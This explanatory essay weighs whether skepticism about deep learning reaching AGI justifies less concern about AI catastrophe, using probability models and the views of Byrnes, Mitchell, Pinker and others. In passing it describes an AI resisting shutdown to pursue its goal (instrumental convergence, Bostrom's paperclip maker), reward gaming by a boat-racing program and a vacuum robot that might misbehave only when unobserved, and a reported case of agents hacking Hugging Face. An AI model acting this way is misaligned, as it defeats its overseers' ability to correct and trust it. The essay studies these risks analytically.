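# Whether skepticism about deep learning's route to general AI supports lower concern about AI danger

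## The inference from doubting deep learning to worrying less

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. Nobody has settled which method will produce it, how soon it will arrive, or whether people would keep control of their future once it did.

The leading AI systems of 2026 use deep learning, in which developers train many-layered neural networks on data. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which developers first train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of their progress has come from scaling, which means using more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers that set the strength of connections in a network) while keeping broadly the same architecture (the system's basic design and learning method).

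Many people doubt that scaling will ever produce AGI, including one of the researchers who won the Turing Award for deep learning. A "skeptic" in this report is anyone with that doubt, whatever they think about danger. Some skeptics go on to argue that scaled neural networks will never reach general intelligence, so AI is no great danger. Danger here means catastrophe, either human extinction or a permanent, near-total loss of human control over the future.

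The inference is incomplete without two further premises. The first is that either nobody will find another route to AGI, or any such route is too far off to matter, or the AGI it produces will be harmless. The second is that AI short of AGI cannot cause a catastrophe. People who make the inference seldom state these premises, and most of the disagreement is about them.

### Two essays that make the step

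Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also doubts deep learning's route to general AI, but he rejects the conclusion that this is a reason to worry less about AI danger. In a set of questions and answers titled *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) identified two essays that he thinks conflate the doubt with the conclusion.

In *Why I am not an AI doomer* (2023), Sarah Constantin accepted nearly everything that worried people believe: AGI is possible, by default it "kills us all", and making an AI value human life is hard and perhaps impossible. She disagreed about the timeline. She put AGI with real agency more than ten years away, because she thought that LLMs and the other main lines of research would not give a machine an adequate model of the world, a grasp of cause and effect, or goals that survive a change in the concepts used to frame them. Byrnes thought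 she should have chosen another title. A LessWrong reader made the same complaint at more length, arguing that someone who thinks alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people intend) is very hard, and AGI merely distant, should still be very worried.

Constantin did have a premise that would complete the inference. She reasoned that if scaling would not produce AGI, the advance had to come from "rare maverick dreamer types" willing to work for years without recognition. There would be few of them, they tend to publish their ideas, and somebody could talk them out of it. This was a claim about careers and funding, and she later gave it up. In *Rethinking AI*, she wrote that she had expected any departure from the prevailing method to be career suicide, but now expects anyone with a halfway credible alternative to get an adequate chance to test it. Later funding supports her revised view.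 *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published by Transformer, reports that AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, two startups whose founders are betting on other routes, have each received more than $1 billion.

She changed her mind about more than funding, and now thinks the industry will sooner or later build minds "fully intelligent in every sense that we are". She no longer knows what to expect after that. She reports that on an emotional level she is still not worried, even though she has given up the argument for being calm.

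The other essay, Venkatesh Rao's *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, makes a philosophical argument. Rao holds that talk of a superintelligent machine with hostile intentions makes sense only if there is something it is like to be that machine, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He thinks a creature gains this inner point of view by meeting a structured world that it can divide into itself and everything else. Text and images scraped from the internet are, in his view, a "junk-heap" of other people's records and not such a world, so a bigger GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) gets no closer to being the thing people fear. A robot with a body and a location might get closer, and Rao allows that there might be a coherent alignment problem if someone gave one enough experience of the right kind, though he thinks this is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

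Byrnes objects that if AGI needs robot bodies, people will build the robots, and the discussion of danger should begin there. A reader asked Rao whether he thinks that nobody will ever build such a machine, that it would not want to crush humanity, or that it would be unable to. Rao has given something like an answer elsewhere, saying that aligning even an embodied AI would be normal engineering, or at worst like coping with sharks or the virus behind Covid-19, and that more computing power would not change that. This premise fills the gap in the argument, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on it. Someone who accepts it can stop worrying about exotic dangers whether or not LLMs reach AGI, while the defects of internet data offer little reassurance to someone who rejects it. The comparison to a virus is also weak reassurance, since Rao concedes that people are not doing well against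 viruses.

### Four strengths of doubt

"Deep learning won't get there" covers at least four claims.

The mildest claim is that more scaling is not enough. People who run the leading laboratories say this too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives about even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to the publication Transformer. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects someone to find a new architecture that improves on the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* treats that remark as an admission of defeat. But the concession is small, because the same companies could find a missing idea or two next year.

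Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning and left Meta to found AMI Labs, makes the stronger claim that *LLMs are not enough*. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports him calling them a dead end. He wants "world models", systems that learn how the world works by observing it. His design would compress what it observes into a more abstract state and make predictions about that state, rather than about the next word or pixel. A second system would act, learn from the consequences and apply the lessons in new situations. A robot running an early version moved unfamiliar objects on command. All of this still consists of neural networks, so LeCun is optimistic about deep learning despite his skepticism about LLMs.

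Others hold that *deep learning is not enough*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of scaling, thinks AI will need to return to symbolic reasoning, in which a program manipulates explicit concepts and rules. Byrnes also holds this view because he expects AGI to resemble the brain, whose networks he does not count as "deep".

The fourth and most sweeping claim is that *no digital machine can achieve general intelligence*. Rao leans this way, since he grants only for the sake of argument that computation could support an inner point of view. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that general intelligence presupposes sentience and that LLMs contain nothing capable of supporting experience. Her argument is about LLMs, but it would lead to this claim if extended to every computer.

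Byrnes distinguishes more finely between candidate routes to "transformative AI", his term for AI that would radically change the world. He letters them A to F. A and B are LLMs, with A the closest to "scale is all you need", and C is a broader class around them. D still uses deep networks, E does not, and he gives F negligible weight. He defines an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who expects A and B, and usually C, to stall before they transform the world. He thinks E is the most likely route. LeCun's preferred route falls between B and E. Marcus is harder to place, because he wants symbols to supplement neural networks, and such a hybrid could fall under D or E.

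The labels have also changed meaning since 2023. Developers now train LLMs extensively on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as code and mathematical proofs. According to Transformer, this training accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning. A skeptic who said in 2023 that text prediction alone would never reach AGI may have been right, but no leading laboratory still relies on text prediction alone.

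How far a doubt about deep learning supports worrying less depends on how many routes to general AI it rules out. The first three claims all leave some routes open, and the people who hold them are often working on those routes. Only the fourth rules out every route, but its usual defence is about conscious experience, while the danger depends on what a machine can do. A planner without conscious experience could still carry out a badly specified goal. Simple systems already do this. In a boat-racing game, a program rewarded for points learned to circle and collect them, and never finished the race.

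### Four things "less worried" can mean

The conclusion of the inference is as ambiguous as its premise. A person who worries less about AI may believe that catastrophe is less likely ever to happen, or only that it is less likely by some date, such as 2035. Or they may think that preparation can wait, or that the problem deserves less money and attention than other problems.

Doubt about deep learning can lower the risk of catastrophe in the near term without lowering the risk that it ever happens. In an invented example, someone gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 90% chance of arriving eventually, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it does arrive. Disappointed by LLMs, this person then cuts the 2035 figure to 20% and leaves the others unchanged. If catastrophe would follow soon after AGI, the chance of catastrophe by 2035 drops from 6% to 2%, but the chance of it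 ever happening stays at 9%. The doubt would reduce the 9% only if it lowered the chance that AGI ever arrives by any route, or the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe.

The urgency of work on AI danger depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when general AI arrives, so a distant arrival leaves no slack if the preparations are long. How much money the work deserves depends on what else the money could do. A skeptic can therefore accept that the long-run danger is unchanged and, without contradiction, spend this year's budget on something else.

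*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that because gains from scaling had slowed and AGI looked remote, policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. It does not dismiss the larger problem, which it says "must eventually be faced", and it supports continued work on the misbehaviour of current systems because this may help with that problem later. This is a careful use of doubt, but its weakness is that it says there is "plenty of time" without estimating how long alignment would take. It also depends on the judgement that the AI agents of July 2025 were nowhere near doing research at the level of an ordinary technician. By 2026 the publication Transformer was describing LLMs as "shockingly capable" of many long, complicated tasks without human oversight. A reader who rejects the 2025 judgement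 would have to give up the commentary's conclusion that the danger is less urgent, but could still accept that it must eventually be faced.

LeCun and Marcus show that doubt about deep learning is only loosely related to worry about AI. LeCun's doubt is milder than Marcus's, yet he has almost no worry. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that he blames recent incidents, including the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, on leaky test environments and poor oversight. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that in Seoul that October he called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that no superhuman system will appear suddenly because AI advances gradually across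 many fields. Only the point about cleverness is a doubt about today's method, and it does not apply to the systems his own company hopes to build. For those, he has to rely on the claims that progress will be gradual and engineering will be good, which need separate evidence.

Gary Marcus strongly doubts deep learning but is also very worried about AI. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) dismisses extinction by 2030, though he expects superintelligence to come "eventually". His main objection to the extinction story is that nobody has shown convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would manage to kill every human, which has little to do with LLMs. He also fears the concentration of power in a few AI companies. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports his warning that AI will cause deaths,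 and in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) he argues that companies cannot be left to police themselves. His doubt lowers the chance of extinction by 2030, but it doesn't reduce the attention he thinks AI needs.

### A fellow skeptic's reply

Byrnes's answer to whether a ceiling on LLMs would show that the worry about AI was wrong all along is "a million times no". He points out that the case for the danger is much older than LLMs. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* described an AI that is told to make paper clips and fights off the people who try to stop it. Both predate the transformer, which appeared in 2017. Neither argument has a premise about predicting text, so limits on text prediction would not refute either of them.

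An argument that predates LLMs does not depend on them, but it can still be a bad argument. One version of the inference survives Byrnes's reply. Many people began to worry when they saw what chatbots could do. If they become convinced that chatbots will not lead anywhere close to AGI, they should return to their earlier level of worry, which will be low if they found the older arguments weak. But they cannot count the failure of LLMs as evidence against those older arguments.

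Byrnes partly blames the confusion on people who are worried about AI. Some people in the field say, when asked, that they put at least even odds on routes outside C, but then talk and act as though A were certain. Outsiders who hear only that talk will naturally assume that refuting A refutes the whole case for concern. Byrnes would be slightly *less* worried if he thought A sufficient, so doubting A makes him more concerned. He grants that skepticism offers a little reassurance, but only about timing. In 2023 he felt fairly safe ruling out transformative AI for that year and probably the next, but he thought 10 or 20 years was more than enough time for researchers to invent, refine and scale a new technique.

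In June 2026 Byrnes added a correction, saying that he stood by the argument but regretted the word "plateau". He noted that chess engines have not plateaued, since Stockfish 18 easily beats Stockfish 17, which easily beats Stockfish 16, yet no chess engine is going to take over the world. He said he should have written that LLMs may keep improving at some things while remaining bad at the things transformative AI requires. A chess engine would "plateau" at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, however strong its chess became.

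The new wording is better because a skeptic no longer has to deny that LLMs are improving. It is also harder to test, since a jump in ability now counts against the skeptic only if it is among the abilities that LLMs are supposed to lack permanently, rather than in any ability at all. To make the claim testable, a skeptic has to name those abilities in advance. Byrnes mostly declines to, because he fears that his ideas are right and that sharing them would bring dangerous AI sooner.

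## How much doubt about one route lowers the probability of catastrophe

A skeptic can estimate how much less to worry. The calculation needs a date, say 2050, and the probabilities of three possible outcomes by then: deep learning has produced the first AGI (d), another architecture has (o), or nobody has built AGI (n). These probabilities add up to 1.

Each case also has a conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if that case comes about. Call these risks cD for deep learning, cO for another architecture and cN for no AGI. The risk cN is above zero if weaker AI could cause a catastrophe without ever becoming general. For AGI built before 2050, the conditional risk includes any catastrophe it causes later, since otherwise a machine finished in 2049 would look safe merely because it had so little time. The total probability of catastrophe is

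d·cD + o·cO + n·cN

Doubt about deep learning takes some probability away from d. Call that amount δ. Because the three cases must still add up to 1, the other two have to absorb it. If a share s goes to other architectures and the rest goes to the case with no AGI, then o rises by sδ and n rises by (1 − s)δ. The total changes by

δ × [s·cO + (1 − s)·cN − cD]

The first two terms in the brackets give the average risk of the futures that take deep learning's place. The doubt lowers the probability of catastrophe if that average is below cD and raises it if the average is above cD. This assumes that the doubt does not change the three conditional risks.

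### A worked example

Suppose someone gives deep learning a 60% chance of producing the first AGI by 2050, other architectures a 10% chance, and no AGI by then a 30% chance. They put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if either kind of AGI is built and at 1% if neither is. Multiplying each probability by its risk gives 12%, 2% and 0.3%, for a total risk of 14.3%.

These numbers are invented, but people defend totals both above and below 14.3%. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) report that in March 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) cites estimates from the blogger Scott Alexander that put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

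Now suppose the person comes to doubt deep learning and cuts its probability from 60% to 10%. Of the 50 points this frees, 20 go to other architectures and 30 to the case with no AGI. The probabilities are now 10% for deep learning, 30% for other architectures and 60% for no AGI. The products become 2%, 6% and 0.6%, and the total risk falls to 8.6%. Cutting confidence in deep learning by five-sixths has therefore reduced the risk by about two-fifths.

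The doubt would raise the total only if cO exceeded about 48.5%, which would make AGI from another architecture almost two and a half times as dangerous as AGI from deep learning. That is possible, for instance if a new method arrived very suddenly, but a skeptic needs a specific reason to believe it.

The result depends heavily on s. With everything else as in the example:

| Share of the lost probability that goes to other architectures (s) | Probability of catastrophe after the doubt | Value of cO above which the doubt would raise it |
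|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | none |
| 0.2 | 6.7% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 8.6% | 48.5% |
| 0.8 | 12.4% | 24.8% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 20% |

Ruling out deep learning and keeping the odds between the other two cases at 1 to 3 would probably make s too low, because o is only the chance that another architecture gets there *first*. This method would give an s of 0.25 and a total of 7.2%. But in some of the futures where deep learning wins in 2035, a rival would have been ready by 2045, and that rival would win if deep learning were ruled out. Money and researchers would also move to the rivals once deep learning had visibly stalled.

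On the other hand, some people doubt deep learning because they think intelligence is much harder than the whole field supposes. For them, s should be close to zero, and it could even be negative if the same reasons make rival approaches less likely to succeed.

Skeptics of both kinds, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, argued in a 2023 public debate against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Byrnes's commentary, *Munk AI debate*, describes LeCun as thinking that human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years by a route that had nothing to do with LLMs. Mitchell thought that LLMs were a dead end and that LeCun's programme would fail too. LeCun's own design is a deep network, so his doubt about LLMs shifts probability within d without lowering it. Mitchell's doubt lowers d a lot and adds little to the probability of other routes, so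 of the two, only she gets much reassurance from thinking that LLMs have fundamental limits.

Doubt about deep learning is less reassuring when the deadline is later. If AGI is possible and people keep working on it, then with no deadline almost all the probability that deep learning loses goes to other architectures. As s approaches 1, the change in the total probability of catastrophe approaches δ × (cO − cD), so whether the total rises or falls depends on which kind of AGI would be more dangerous. Suppose AGI from deep learning carries a 20% risk. Shifting 50 points of probability to another architecture lowers the total by 5 points if that architecture carries a 10% risk, and raises it by 5 if it carries a 30% risk. A later arrival could also lower cO if people used the extra years well.

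### Proof and evidence

Doubt about deep learning does not logically imply anything about danger. Someone could consistently set d at zero, give other architectures a 90% chance of succeeding by 2050, set cO at 90%, and arrive at a risk of about 81%. Byrnes makes a similar complaint about the 2023 debate, in which all four speakers kept arguing about LLMs and dates even though the motion specified no line of research and no period. He writes that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat.

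He is right about the motion. But doubt about deep learning can lower the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 without proving anything, and it does so whenever the expression in the brackets is negative. The expression is negative for most plausible numbers, because the doubt shifts some probability from deep learning to a future without AGI, which is usually much safer.

The rules of probability also require a person's estimate of catastrophe today to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after good and bad news about deep learning, weighted by how likely each kind of news is. So if good news would raise their estimate, bad news has to lower it. In the debate, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, who argued for the motion, thought that superhuman AI might be 5 to 20 years away, and they based much of their case for that on LLMs. A failure of LLMs should therefore reassure them somewhat.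 Byrnes was unhappy that Bengio came close to conceding that the worry *requires* AGI within 20 years. That concession would have made doubt about deep learning look decisive, when it only lowers the probability of catastrophe.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) goes too far in the other direction. The survey sorts arguments against worrying about AI by the type of mistake it attributes to each. Its heading "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry" covers the claims that nobody can see a path from current tools to AGI and that current methods may not scale. The survey is right that it would be a mistake to conclude from these claims that nobody needs to prepare, but using them to lower the probability of catastrophe from 14.3% to 8.6% is ordinary reasoning.

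The survey also includes a cleverer argument, that catastrophe requires a long series of conditions and that the failure of any one would prevent it. This is true of a single route to catastrophe, but the total probability is a sum over three routes, and a failed condition on the deep-learning route would not block the other two.

### The chance that the skeptic is wrong

A skeptic who is certain that deep learning will not produce AGI by 2050 would set d to zero. With s still at 0.4, the probability of AGI from other architectures would be 34% and the probability of no AGI would be 66%, making the total probability of catastrophe about 7.5%. But the argument that convinced this skeptic might be worthless, in which case the original figures would apply and the total would be 14.3%. If the chance of that is one in six, the total is five-sixths of 7.5% plus one-sixth of 14.3%, or 8.6%. This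 is the same result as in the first example, because a skeptic who is five-sixths sure has the same beliefs as one who gives deep learning a 10% chance.

Here the allowance for error adds only about one percentage point, but it matters far more to someone with a more reassuring argument. A skeptic might think that nobody will build AGI by 2050 with any architecture. If they are certain, their total probability of catastrophe is the 1% that comes from weaker AI. If they allow a 10% chance that their whole outlook is mistaken and the original figures were right, the total is 2.3%, and more than half of it comes from the possibility of error. With a 1% chance of error, the total is about 1.1%. Being 90% rather than 99% confident therefore roughly doubles this skeptic's estimate of the risk, though people seldom make that difference explicit.

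Byrnes thinks nobody should be more than 99% confident that the field is over 30 years from a given goal. Thirty years before he wrote, deep learning was an obscure corner of AI and people boasted of home computers with 8 megabytes of memory. He also points out that researchers are already working on most of what skeptics think is missing, including causal reasoning, built-in intuitive physics, and learning through a body and social contact. He objects just as much to 99% confidence that a goal is *less* than 30 years away.

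Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, gives an example from 2022, when he and Pinker disagreed about sums such as adding one trophy to two trophies on a table, which GPT-2 and GPT-3 had failed. Pinker guessed that larger models would not get past such failures, but GPT-4 did. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off but sees no compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point, such as just below human ability. This gives a skeptic good reason to put the chance of being wrong nearer 10% than 1%, though it falls well short of showing that deep learning will reach AGI.

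### How low can doubt alone bring the estimate?

Many people who are not worried put the risk far below 8.6%, and doubt about whether AGI will arrive can explain only part of the gap. Growiec and Prettner's model makes it possible to separate the parts. They start with the probability p1 that "transformative AI" arrives, by which they mean AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. This is a somewhat higher bar than AGI. They multiply it by the probability p2 that such an AI takes over the most important decisions, and then by the probability p3 that its goals conflict with human flourishing. They add a second way for things to go wrong, in which the goals are good to begin with but later go astray, and the AI cannot be corrected (p4). The result is

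p1·p2·[p3 + (1 − p3)·p4]

They do not distinguish between architectures, and they assume that AI poses no existential risk if transformative AI never arrives, which amounts to setting cN to zero. The probability that it arrives is p1, and every later probability is conditional on arrival. Doubt about arrival therefore lowers the total risk only in proportion, so halving p1 halves the total.

Growiec and Prettner use several sets of made-up probabilities, which they warn readers not to attribute to anyone. One set, "Radically Agnostic", has all four probabilities at 50% and gives a total probability of catastrophe of 19%. Another, "Nothing Ever Changes", has arrival at 20% and the other three at 10%, and gives 0.38%. The second total is about fifty times smaller. The lower chance of arrival accounts for a factor of 2.5, and the drop in conditional risk from 37.5% to 1.9% accounts for the other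 factor of about 20.

A skeptic can therefore get from 14.3% to well under 1% in two ways. They can be almost certain that no AGI is coming and that weaker AI is harmless, though they could be wrong. Or they can argue that AGI would probably be safe if it came.

### When the reasons for doubt also make AGI look safer

The inference becomes much stronger if the reasons for doubting deep learning are also reasons to expect any AGI to behave well, because the skeptic could then lower both d and cO. Mitchell makes an argument of this kind.

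Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, answered a scenario from the AI researcher Stuart Russell in which a superintelligent climate-control system, told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, decides to get rid of the people. Mitchell argued that a machine cannot be that clever and that obtuse at once. In her view, human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and emotions, desires and a sense of self cannot easily be removed from it. She argued that a machine with general intelligence would develop its goals along with the rest of its mind, by living in human society, and that "common sense, values and social judgment" would moderate how it pursued them. She thought such a machine was many decades away, "if not centuries".

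Mitchell (2021) set out the evidence two years later in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, where she argues that it is a fallacy to think intelligence is all in the brain. Neuroscientists have found that the brain structures behind thought are closely linked to those that control the senses and movement. Work in psychology and linguistics suggests that many abstract concepts, perhaps all, are built on bodily experience, which is why everyday language is full of physical metaphors. Deep networks, she writes, are like a brain in a vat, taking in data without acting in the world. If she is right, they lack something that general intelligence needs, and any machine that has it will also have something like human values.

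Suppose the skeptic in the example gives her argument even odds of being correct, and would put cO at 1% instead of 20% if it is. Then cO averages 10.5%, and the total falls from 8.6% to about 5.8%. Doubt about deep learning alone could not have produced this drop. A skeptic who expects deep learning to stall for lack of data or money has no such reason to lower cO.

However, the argument doesn't justify a lower probability of catastrophe in the 10% case where deep learning does lead to general AI. If a network with no body and no childhood reached general intelligence, that would be strong evidence against Mitchell's claim that competence needs them, and so against her reason for expecting good values. A skeptic who relies on her should therefore leave cD at 20%, or perhaps raise it. Something similar applies to the other architectures. If Mitchell's view also implies that AGI is many decades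 away, then AGI arriving by 2050 would be evidence against her view, so even odds are generous.

Her evidence is also weaker on values than on intelligence. It comes from humans, a single evolved species, so it leaves open whether other designs could work. Mitchell says of her 2019 claim, "I can't prove it", and in 2021 she wrote only that it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated. Part of her account is also outdated, because the 2021 paper lists conversation among the hardest things for machines, and chatbots now converse fluently without a body.

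An AI could have values without having good ones. In her Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Mitchell argues that an AI's goals would probably have to grow out of its own "social and cultural upbringing", but she does not claim there that the goals would be good. Some people do great harm despite having had a human upbringing, so an argument for lower concern needs some reason to expect machines to turn out better than they did.

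### Pinker's different argument

Pinker is just as calm as Mitchell about a robot takeover, but his argument partly contradicts hers. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he separates intelligence from goals: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that people want to dominate one another because natural selection is competitive, whereas engineers design machines and could make them as selfless as they liked. Mitchell thinks that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports such a separation.

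Pinker comes closer to her view when he discusses machines that follow an instruction to disaster, such as Bostrom's paper-clip maker. He calls these stories self-refuting because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. He writes that balancing conflicting goals "*is* intelligence", rather than an extra that engineers might forget to add, and that the same is true of working out what a speaker intends. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by his description of most of the doom scenarios as preposterous, beginning with the paper clips.

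None of this depends on doubt about deep learning. Pinker does argue in another essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, that neural networks are nowhere near general intelligence, but he offers this as a separate reason to doubt a sudden takeover. His points about goals and the limits of intelligence apply to AGI from any architecture, so they lower cD as much as cO, and he would have little more reason to worry if he changed his mind about neural networks. If those points brought both cD and cO down to 1%, the same as cN, the total would be 1% however much the skeptic doubted deep learning.

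### Competence without goodwill

Byrnes answers Mitchell that "common sense" covers both how the world *is* (mice are smaller than elephants) and how people *ought* to behave (it is bad to murder a friend and take his belongings). A high-functioning sociopath has plenty of the first kind and knows all about the second, but is not moved by it. Byrnes expects AI to turn out the same way unless people make a specific effort and have new technical ideas. He does not deny that a mind needs motives of some kind, and he thinks curiosity may be essential to learning, but a curious mind need not be kind.

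The same distinction weakens Pinker's point about understanding. Mitchell's column has an example much like the boat-racing program. A programmer's robot vacuum cleaner learned to drive backwards because its training rewarded speed and penalised only collisions of the front bumper. A much more intelligent vacuum cleaner would know that its owner wanted it to avoid the furniture. But if its training had taught it to care only about speed and the front bumper, it would still drive backwards, and might learn to do so when he was out of the room. Pinker has a good case against disasters that come from misunderstanding, but it doesn't cover an AI that understands its instructions and has no motive to follow them.

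Bostrom's "instrumental convergence" thesis holds that a machine can reach almost any ambitious goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. An AI could therefore seek power and resist its owners to achieve a goal that has nothing to do with domination. Pinker is right that machines did not evolve to compete, but that does not answer this argument. His better reply is that people would test such a system before giving it control of anything important, and would improve it gradually, as they do with other technology. If he is right, the conditional risk of catastrophe is lower for every route to general AI, and this reply also does not depend on whether deep learning works.

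The general principle behind Byrnes's reply is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more cautious claim: minds of similar intelligence won't necessarily share similar values. This is enough to refute the claim that a highly intelligent machine *must* be good, as is the example of one competent sociopath. But it only concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that people who worry about AI slide from "an unfriendly AI is possible" to "an unfriendly AI is likely", which needs a separate argument.

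The sociopath example has the same limit. Most clever people are not sociopaths, so someone who took humans as a guide to machines might reasonably expect competent machines to usually have goodwill. Byrnes would answer that humans are a poor guide, because people have innate social drives that a machine will lack unless somebody works out how to build them in. That claim concerns how particular learning systems acquire their motives, and it could hold for some architectures but not others. Neither the sociopath example nor Mitchell's evidence about human brains is enough to determine whether cO should be 2% or 40%.

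## Whether a later arrival gives useful time to prepare

A skeptic's best argument for worrying less is that AGI could be dangerous, but extra years to prepare will make it less so. If AGI arrives in 2060 instead of 2035, researchers have 25 more years to learn how to give a machine safe goals, and governments have just as long to build agencies that could inspect one. Engineers can also correct faults one at a time as they appear in weaker systems. Delay would then make catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives, as well as postponing it.

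Dileep George, who works on both neuroscience and AI, has held a version of this view for a decade while trying to build AGI himself. He compares LLMs to the airships of the early 1900s, which were far ahead of the Wright brothers' first aeroplanes but were later overtaken by them. He wants to work out the learning algorithm of the human cortex and reproduce it in a machine. He co-founded Vicarious to do this, later moved to Google DeepMind, and in February 2026 took charge of AGI research at Astera, a California foundation. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promises more than $1 billion for brain-inspired AI over the coming decade.

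In *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World ‘Thrive’* (2016), George predicted that human-level AI would take many years and several fundamental discoveries. He expected each step to be useful enough, and interesting enough to the public, that its makers would announce it rather than hide it. In *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor* (2024), an interview with Daniel Faggella for The Trajectory, he added that people would notice and adapt if AI caused problems during this gradual development.

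The safety researcher Rohin Shah has explained why that might work. In an argument quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, he says that AI systems will probably fail in minor ways before they fail in ways that could kill everyone, and that people will learn from the minor failures. His example is fairness, which became a large research field after people noticed that AI systems were treating groups of people unequally. In 2019 Shah estimated a 90% chance that things would go well by default.

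### What a delay could be worth

A simple model puts a number on the extra time. Suppose that preparation takes 15 years and starts today, and that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it arrives. The chance that it is still absent then halves with each passing of the median, m. If people wait w years before starting and then need L years of work, the chance that they finish before AGI arrives is

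2^(−(w + L)/m)

If the median arrival time for AGI is 5 years and preparation takes 15, the chance that AGI has not yet arrived halves three times during the work, leaving a 12.5% chance of being ready. A median of 20 years raises that chance to about 59%. If people respond to the later date by starting 10 years late, it falls to about 42%, partly because there is a 29% chance that AGI arrives before they begin.

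Suppose AGI carries a 25% risk of catastrophe if it arrives before people are prepared and a 5% risk if they are ready. Given the figures above, the average risk is 22.5% with the early median and about 13% with the later one. The late start on preparation raises the second average to nearly 17%, which removes more than a third of the benefit of the delay.

The model is most sensitive to the length of the preparations, which nobody knows:

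| Years of preparation needed | Median arrival in 5 years, start now | Median arrival in 20 years, start now | Median arrival in 20 years, start in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 84% | 59% |
| 15 | 12.5% | 59% | 42% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 35% | 25% |
| 60 | 0.02% | 12.5% | 9% |

If people start immediately, the result depends only on the ratio of L to m. Someone who expects AGI in 20 years and thinks alignment will take 60 years is therefore no better placed than someone who expects AGI in 5 years and thinks alignment will take 15 years.

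Many skeptics would reject the constant yearly chance because they are confident that AGI won't arrive soon. Suppose AGI cannot arrive in the next ten years, and the median arrival is ten years after that, so the overall median is still 20 years. Starting 15 years of work now gives a 71% chance of finishing in time, while starting in ten years gives 35%. The safe decade makes an early start more valuable because any work done in that decade is finished before AGI can arrive.

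The model also treats readiness as all or nothing, and it assumes that nothing speeds up both AGI and the preparations, as AI tools that help with research would. Its most doubtful assumption is that people will use the time to prepare at all.

### Obvious problems that stay unsolved

Byrnes replied to George in 2024. He shares George's view of the technology, and at the time he was no keener than George on government regulation of large training runs, but he disagrees with George about whether people will adapt.

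Byrnes begins with problems that have been obvious and severe for years but remain unsolved: Russia's invasion of Ukraine, climate change, cancer and the possibility of a pandemic far deadlier than Covid-19. He admits that he picked these examples to suit his case. They are still enough to support the only claim he uses them for, which is that "people will solve it once it's obvious" is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

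The ozone layer is a good example for George's side. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. Researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Only a few companies made the gases, and substitutes were within reach. The leading AI systems also come from a few companies, but no harmless substitute would earn those companies the same money. The ozone response also depended on early work, since scientists had studied the chemistry for over a decade before researchers reported the hole.

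Byrnes next argues that collective action is hard, especially between countries. The Soviet Union ratified the 1970s treaty against biological weapons but secretly continued a huge programme to develop them. Yet in the same decade it worked with the United States to eradicate smallpox. Nuclear weapons are a more encouraging precedent than biological ones. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today nine do.

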